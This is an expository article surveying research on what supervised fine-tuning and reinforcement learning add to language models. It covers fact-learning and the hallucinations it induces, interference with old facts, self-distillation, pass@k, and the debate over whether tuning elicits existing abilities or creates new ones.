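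The researchers call these errors *hallucinations*, meaning wrong answers to questions that the model could answer before tuning. The clearest case is a model trained only on unknown facts, whose accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Fine-tuning a model on facts it already knows can improve its recall of facts that are not in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on maybe-known facts answered 69.9% of the maybe-known test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model fine-tuned on highly known facts. The two models did equally well on highly known questions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining but learns more than style from fine-tuning, because the choice of examples affects how well it uses that knowledge.

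Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented the late decline in accuracy, and the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered both early and late in training. But it answered only 59% of the questions at the early stopping point, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The experiment used one model, and 50 passes is far more than instruction tuning normally takes.

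### Why new facts disturb old ones

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first taught the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining on short biographies. They then used facts about half of the 2,000 as known facts for fine-tuning, and facts about the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

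The table compares a model fine-tuned only on known people with four others. Each of those four learned one attribute from new people only and the other three from known people.

| Attribute tested | All training facts known | This attribute's facts unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

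This took only three passes, after which the model could answer about half of the unknown questions it had trained on. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 points. Larger models were not safer. In Qwen2.5-32B, a single pass removed about 74% of the accuracy on the affected attribute. The design is an extreme case because every training example for that attribute was unknown. With some known examples of the attribute in the training data, accuracy fell slowly until unknown ones dominated.

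Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention. They measured how much attention weight the model gave to the person's name as it produced the first token of an answer. This weight fell along with accuracy, which suggests that the model was relying more on the rest of the question. When they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values, errors on the affected attribute fell. Errors on a separate set of real-world questions fell too, but there the weight on the name dropped even further, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

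The damage also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. When the researchers trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy on that task fell by 25.6%. It fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on reworded versions of the original questions.

In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts for the first four fifths of the data and known facts for the last fifth. Its accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples evenly through training worked less well. The known examples were about different people from the test questions, so they could not have taught the model the test answers. Those answers must have remained in the weights, and the unknown facts had mainly damaged the model's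 ability to retrieve them.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe the errors as forgetting, caused by new facts interfering with old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. They also tried two remedies. One updates only the attention weights. The other, *self-distillation*, saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts and adds a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

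$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention weights protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. With self-distillation, the model learned nearly all the new facts and kept most of the old ones. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept 85% to 86% of the old facts after ordinary fine-tuning and about 95% after self-distillation.

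The researchers then invented up to a million places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes as names. The model learned all of them. Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but training on the codes never lowered it by more than 4 points, so a lack of capacity did not cause the drop.

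Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a matrix that turns a vector for each place, $k$, into scores for countries. One training step on a new place $j$ in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors for the two countries, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places' vectors are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. With 10,000 new facts and four kinds of name, average similarity to real cities was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, and accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

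An alternative to the interference explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with the results for codes, since the model had to learn just as many unfamiliar answers. But a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like an ordinary place, and this would also leave real cities unaffected when the new names are codes. The internal vectors of real places moved about twice as far when the model learned name-like places as when it learned codes, which is better evidence for interference. Interference and guessing may both contribute.

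### One hundred news events

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can learn new facts and reason with them. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the training cutoff of Llama 3 8B, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. One direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The two-step version was who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus), and to answer it the model would have to know already who her father is.

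The experiment started with two models: the base model, and a version tuned on 2,700 older questions to recall a relevant event and then reason in steps. Both were then fine-tuned on the events, with the direct question as the prompt and the event and answer as the response. For comparison, the event was also put in the prompt without training on it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

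| Starting model | Question | Before | After fine-tuning on events | Event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base | Two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Tuned to reason | Direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Tuned to reason | Two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Scores on the direct questions after fine-tuning are weak evidence of knowledge, because each of those questions was a training prompt. A model could memorise the reply without being able to use the fact in any other way. The two-step questions are better evidence, since neither they nor their answers were in the event training data.

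Part of the base model's rise from 12% to 37% may come from learning the response format, which included step-by-step reasoning. The other model could already produce that format, so its rise from 27% to 55% is hard to explain unless supervised tuning taught it some of the new events and it could combine them with older knowledge.

Raghavendra and colleagues' results give little support to their further conclusion that tuning a model to reason helps it absorb new facts. On two-step questions, fine-tuning on the events added 25 points to the base model's score and 28 to that of the model tuned to reason, and a difference of three questions in a hundred could easily be chance. The model tuned to reason scored higher after learning the events mainly because it had scored higher before. It scored 32% on direct questions before being taught the events, which suggests that it already knew or could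 guess some of them.

Tuning to reason made a clearer difference when the event was in the prompt, where two-step accuracy rose by 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model. The experiment therefore shows both new knowledge and better use of knowledge, but the improvement in use was clearest for facts in the prompt.

The form of the training data mattered too. When the researchers trained the base model on the event texts alone, without questions, it answered 35% of the direct questions and 16% of the two-step ones. They did not test whether either model had lost older facts, so the experiment provides no evidence about the harm that the other studies measured.

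### What ordinary instruction data teaches

Most instruction data is not designed to teach facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the facts in such data a base model can already produce. The study took 3,468 English requests and responses from OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and used a second model to split the responses into separate claims. The second model then wrote five questions for each claim that required factual knowledge, and the base version of Qwen3-4B answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions elicited it and no more than two elicited a contradiction.

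By this standard, the base model already knew 79.4% of the claims. Many of the rest would not count as "unknown" on Gekhman and colleagues' scale, where "unknown" means that none of 170 answers was correct.

Becker and colleagues then removed the unknown claims from the responses, replaced a response with a refusal if too little of it remained, and tuned the base model on the result. They tested the tuned model on 500 requests for biographies and 500 about a wider range of subjects.

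| Test | Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Known claims only | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Wider range | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Wider range | Known claims only | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

On biographies, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but much of this improvement came from the model answering less often. It refused half the requests and made about half as many supported claims.

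To isolate the effect of unknown claims, the researchers built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. When the model already knew all the factual claims in the other responses, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported, and it refused 214 times. When it knew half of them, the figures were 39.5% and 13, and when it knew none, they were 39.1% and 4. This is probably because refusals teach a model when to decline only if the other responses stay within what it knows. Unknown claims in instruction data may therefore do most of their harm by teaching the model to answer when it should not, whether or not it learns the claims.

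Ordinary instruction data can also cause some forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five passes and tested it on facts it had known well. The base model answered 82.0% of the questions correctly, and accuracy across their runs peaked at 86.9%. Ordinary tuning ended at 79.5%, a small net loss, and self-distillation ended at 85.2%.

Supervised tuning can therefore add facts, from a hundred news events to a million invented places. It does so reliably only with data that state the facts directly and, usually, many passes over them. Without a safeguard such as self-distillation, this training can lower the model's accuracy on facts it knew well by 10 to 15 points. Ordinary instruction data mostly repeat what the base model can already recall, and a few passes will probably leave many of the remaining facts unlearned. For typical instruction tuning,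 Zhou and colleagues were probably right that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, although tuning can add more. Their claim is less certain for recent datasets with millions of responses, because none of these studies counted the facts that a model gains or loses at that scale.

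## Reweighted behaviour or new capability

Researchers who think that tuning adds little often describe it as *reweighting*: some of the base model's possible responses become more probable and others less. Without further detail, this description fits every tuned model, because a base model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. If the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability of $p(y \mid x)$ and the tuned model gives it $q(y \mid x)$, then

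$$q(y \mid x) = w(x, y)\, p(y \mid x), \qquad w(x, y) = \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The weight $w$ is always finite. It might be 1.1 for a greeting and $10^{200}$ for a proof too unlikely for anyone ever to sample from the base model, and both changes would count as reweighting. Calling a change reweighting is informative only if we also state how much sampling or search the base model may use.

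### Behaviour within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build their account on such a limit. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can practically produce within stated budgets for sampling, search and further training. Tuning elicits a capability if it makes behaviour inside this set more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviour into the set. They distinguish four regimes:

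| Regime | The behaviour in the base model | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common under ordinary sampling | Training makes it stable |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but present among many samples | Training selects the rare successes and makes them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a series of improbable steps | Search, tools or checks on single steps change how the model produces solutions |
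| Unsupported | No probability at all | New information or a different model |

Li and Liu place much of instruction following, format control and style in the first regime. The last regime, taken literally, is empty because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. They treat it as a limiting case and use "unsupported" to mean out of reach for a particular model, budget and training process.

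The border between the middle two regimes also depends on the budget. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. A complete sample is right with probability $10^{-10}$, so the solution is out of reach for plain sampling. But if a program checks each step and the model retries the wrong ones, it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all, which makes the solution easy to reach.

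Li and Liu offer accessible support as an aid to diagnosis and do not define a single way to measure it. In practice, researchers mostly use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each sample has probability $p = 0.02$ of being right, 64 samples will include at least one right answer about 73% of the time. Researchers average this probability over the questions to score a whole test.

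Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha et al., 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, and another solves each of them half the time. The first model has higher average accuracy, at 60% compared with 50%, but its pass@256 is about 85%, while the second model's is practically 100%.

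Pass@k has two weaknesses as a measure of which questions a model can solve. A model that fails a question 256 times may still be able to solve it, since its true success rate could be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). A model can also pass by guessing. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%.

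In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky guesses by reading a base model's solutions to problems it had solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME 2024, excluding one ambiguous case. This model, at least, did not solve most of these problems by luck alone.

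### How far a reward can raise a rare answer

Reinforcement learning often combines a reward for good responses with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $R$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The best possible $q$ is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

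where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of right answers by $e^5$, or about 148.4, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model is right 2% of the time, the weights are $0.02 \times 148.4 = 2.97$ for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones, so the tuned model is right about 75% of the time. That is about the chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 samples from the base model.

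Suppose the base model is right with probability $10^{-9}$. The same calculation gives about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 148 times as high, but a user would still need several million samples to see the right answer.

With a weaker penalty, $\beta$ of about 0.046, the formula gives 75% even for the answer that started at $10^{-9}$, so the mathematics sets no firm limit on what a reward can do. In practice, training may be unable to find the best distribution the formula describes, because it can reward a right answer only after the model has produced one. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, the model would need about 700 million attempts to have an even chance of producing one.

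Li and Liu extend the formula to supervised tuning by treating the demonstrations as if they defined a reward. In place of $-R$ they put an "energy",

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(x, y) = -\beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of responses in the training data. A response has low energy if it is more common in the demonstrations than in the base model's output. Substituting this into the formula gives $q^* = p_{\text{demo}}$, whatever the value of $\beta$. In other words, a perfectly fitted model copies its demonstrations. Li and Liu note that supervised tuning never computes this energy and simply minimises its usual loss.

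The extension is therefore closer to a restatement than a prediction, but it shows one difference between the methods. Supervised tuning can train on the right answer before the model ever produces it, because the answer is in the data. A response with a base probability of $10^{-9}$ has a loss of about 20.7 nats, and training can start to lower that loss at once. However, raising the probability of one training response may be only memorisation. To count as a new capability, the improvement has to carry over to questions outside the training data, which the formula does not cover.

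### Why the source of the demonstrations matters

Supervised tuning uses the same loss whether a person, a stronger model or the model itself wrote the responses. The model could already produce the responses it wrote itself, but responses from a stronger model may contain methods or facts that the base model would not produce in any realistic number of attempts. Li and Liu argue that comparing supervised tuning with reinforcement learning means little without stating where the demonstrations came from.

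Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, use a measure from earlier work, the *coverage profile*, that makes this idea exact. With $\pi_D$ for the source of the demonstrations and $\pi$ for the model, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of the source's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less probable. Suppose this share is 10% for $N = 100$. A theorem they cite then guarantees that, if a checker picks the best of about 600 samples from the model, its success rate will be within 15 percentage points of the source's.

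The guarantee can be far too pessimistic for long answers, because it depends on exact wording and the base model may give an equally good answer with different wording. The source's probabilities are also usually unknown, so Malladi and colleagues use pass@k in their experiments instead.

Kim and colleagues directly tested the effect of the training solutions' source. They tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on correct solutions to MATH training questions. In one run the base model generated the solutions, and in another a version of the same model trained with RLVR generated them.

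| Source of the solutions | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| The base model | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Its RLVR version | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Learning from its own solutions hardly helped the base model with new questions, while learning from the RLVR version's solutions brought it almost level with that version, which scored 74.8%. Yet the RLVR version could not solve a wider range of test questions, with a pass@256 of 97.0% compared with 97.2% for the base model. Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had produced solutions of a quality missing from the base model's output. If they are right, a model can reach the correct answer to nearly every question, given enough attempts, and still rarely write solutions worth learning from.

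Training on a stronger model's responses is not enough to teach a skill that those responses do not cover. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had learned ChatGPT's style well. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model did too in 81% of cases, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for a second response from ChatGPT.

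Scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving stayed flat or fell. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The broad data came mostly from conversations users had shared, and the targeted data were 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
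| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues take the results as evidence that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that a modest amount of tuning teaches it to draw on knowledge it already has.

Some of these differences may come from the scoring, which required an exact match. This can lower the score of a model that has learned to answer correctly in full, friendly sentences, and raise the score of one that has practised answers of a few words. The study still shows that people can rate an imitation model highly when its knowledge has not improved. It does not rule out that imitation can extend a model's capabilities, because the broad data gave little practice in the tested skills.

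### Pass@k before and after supervised tuning

Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether supervised tuning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They sampled 256 solutions from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model for each of 7,500 training questions and dropped every question that it never solved. They then tuned the model on the remaining questions, using up to four correct solutions to each from a much stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The tuned model could learn QwQ-32B's way of reasoning, but only from questions that the base model had already solved at least once.

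Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the advantage disappeared at large $k$, where the two models' pass@k curves met and even crossed. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This is elicitation by Li and Liu's definition, even though the demonstrations came from a stronger model.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues measured a model of the same size that DeepSeek had tuned on about 800,000 responses from R1. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that demonstrations expand what a model can solve only if they contain new knowledge.

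This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out others. DeepSeek's model was trained on at least 25 times as many responses, from a different teacher, so it may simply have had more training on harder problems. The gap also amounts to only four of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. A better test would compare training on questions that the base model sometimes solves with training on questions that it never solves, using equal numbers of responses from one teacher.

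Training also seemed to remove the ability to solve some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 18 of the test questions only one to four times in 256 attempts. The model that Kim and colleagues tuned never solved seven of these, and DeepSeek's model never solved two. Chance explains part of this, because a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a question will fail every attempt in a fresh set of 256 about 37% of the time.

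Other studies also found that DeepSeek's distilled models could solve more problems than their base models, even when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues reported this for the 7-billion-parameter version, whereas they found that RLVR models fell behind their base models once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found the same gain with 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, although the tuned model failed on some problems that the base model had solved. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) grouped 256 solutions per problem by how similar their wording was. DeepSeek's models produced more distinct correct groups than their base models, and Matsutani and colleagues infer that supervised tuning taught them new strategies. But a model with more correct solutions can form more groups even without new strategies,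 and two groups may differ only in wording.

Supervised tuning on less ambitious data can reduce pass@k. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes training runs in which pass@k soon began to fall while accuracy kept rising. *LP-SFT* (2026) attributes a similar decline to the loss function, which lowers the probability of reasonable alternatives to the training response. Such declines fit the loss of variety after tuning, since similar attempts tend to fail together. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent decline in models trained by reinforcement learning, but it reports results for 5 and 10 attempts, and Yue and colleagues found that base models did better only at larger values of $k$.

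The decline can be avoided. Malladi and colleagues changed supervised tuning so that it skips the responses whose loss has already fallen most since the start of training. Olmo 3 7B tuned this way reached a pass@16 of 78.8% on MBPP+, a programming test, compared with 74.7% after ordinary tuning, but its accuracy on a single attempt was lower, at 51.4% compared with 53.0%. The same base model and data can therefore lead to different reach, depending on how the training uses them.

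### Base models that outscore their tuned versions

If tuning mostly elicits existing ability, a base model with enough attempts should match its tuned version. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compares released chat models with their base versions, again with 20 attempts per problem, and reports that the base models often do better. On GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), the base model scored higher in seven of the eight pairs. The table shows five of them.

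| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The largest gap was 32.67 points, for Llama 3 70B. With eight worked examples, most of the gaps nearly vanished. The researchers suggest that tuned models depend more on examples in the prompt.

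The zero-shot scores probably understate the ability of the larger tuned models. Tuned Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below tuned Qwen3 0.6B on zero-shot school mathematics, but reached 95.8% when given eight examples.

The program also generated the base and tuned models' attempts differently. For the base models, it started each of the 20 attempts with a different likely first token and then always picked the most probable token, which forced the attempts to differ. For the tuned models, it drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which leaves almost no randomness. At that temperature, a token that is normally half as probable as the leading one becomes about a million times less probable than it. The tuned models' 20 attempts were therefore close to one attempt repeated. This matters a great deal because a model that solves a problem one time in five will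 solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 99% of the time.

Tuned models also had to put their reasoning and a short answer into a JSON object, a strict data format, while base models could write freely. A small language model then extracted the base models' first final answer. On MATH500, changing only the scoring program reduced the lead of base Qwen3 14B from 10.8 points to 0.8.

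The study also covers MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. Without worked examples in the prompt, base models outscored their instruction-tuned counterparts in 44 of the 56 combinations of model and question category. But the published scores of the two 3-billion-parameter base models, which come from different developers, are identical in six of seven categories, so at least one model's scores are probably wrong. If those two pairs are excluded, base models led in 30 of the remaining 42 combinations.

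Guessing may explain some of the remaining lead. Base Qwen3 0.6B scored 93% on diagnosis questions but 5% on questions about dates. Diagnosis questions usually ask for a score on a short scale, so 20 deliberately varied attempts can cover most of the possible answers.

The experiment shows that large base models can solve nearly all GSM8K problems within 20 varied attempts. It does not show that tuning made the models worse at mathematics, because the base and tuned versions were sampled differently. The researchers leave a comparison using the same sampling method to future work.

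### Disagreements about facts and about a word

The case for elicitation, the view that tuning draws out abilities a base model already has, rests mainly on how little help base models need. A base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 97% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Ten flawed examples can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so they must have made it use what it already knew. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' short programs, which limit added information instead of samples, also support this view.

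The case that training creates new capabilities is stronger when extra attempts do not let the base model catch up. DeepSeek's distilled model kept its lead on AIME 2025 when the base model's attempts doubled. Yu and colleagues also cite work in which models trained on simple skills combined them to solve unseen, more complex problems. The case is strongest for facts, since a base model cannot already know about a place invented after it was trained.

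These arguments partly concern different training data, but two factual questions remain. The first is how much of the gain from a stronger teacher comes from new knowledge, better methods or more practice. The second is whether ordinary instruction data, as opposed to mathematics and code, changes pass@k at large values of k. Comparing both models at several values of k, with the same prompts and sampling, could answer both questions.

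Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose tuning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 75%. With a budget of 64 attempts, the base model has a 6% chance of solving the problem, and many people would call the improvement a new capability. With 4,096 attempts it has a 98% chance, and the same improvement looks like elicitation. The choice of budget depends on the purpose. A programmer with good automatic tests can use a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but someone who asks for medical advice and cannot check the answer needs a model that is nearly always right the first time.

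Whether tuning reweights behaviour or adds a capability also depends on the size of the task. In the earlier example, the base model got each of ten steps right 10% of the time. If tuning raises this to 95%, the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take. But its chance of completing the whole solution rises from one in ten billion to about 60%, which is a new capability for anyone limited to plain sampling.

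Pass@k can even make a plainly new fact look like existing ability. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries a million invented places belonged to. Before that training, a model that guessed evenly among 200 countries would have had about a 72% chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 attempts. By the pass@k standard, the model could already answer, although it had no information about the place. For facts, a better standard is whether the model prefers the right answer to the wrong ones more often than chance would predict.
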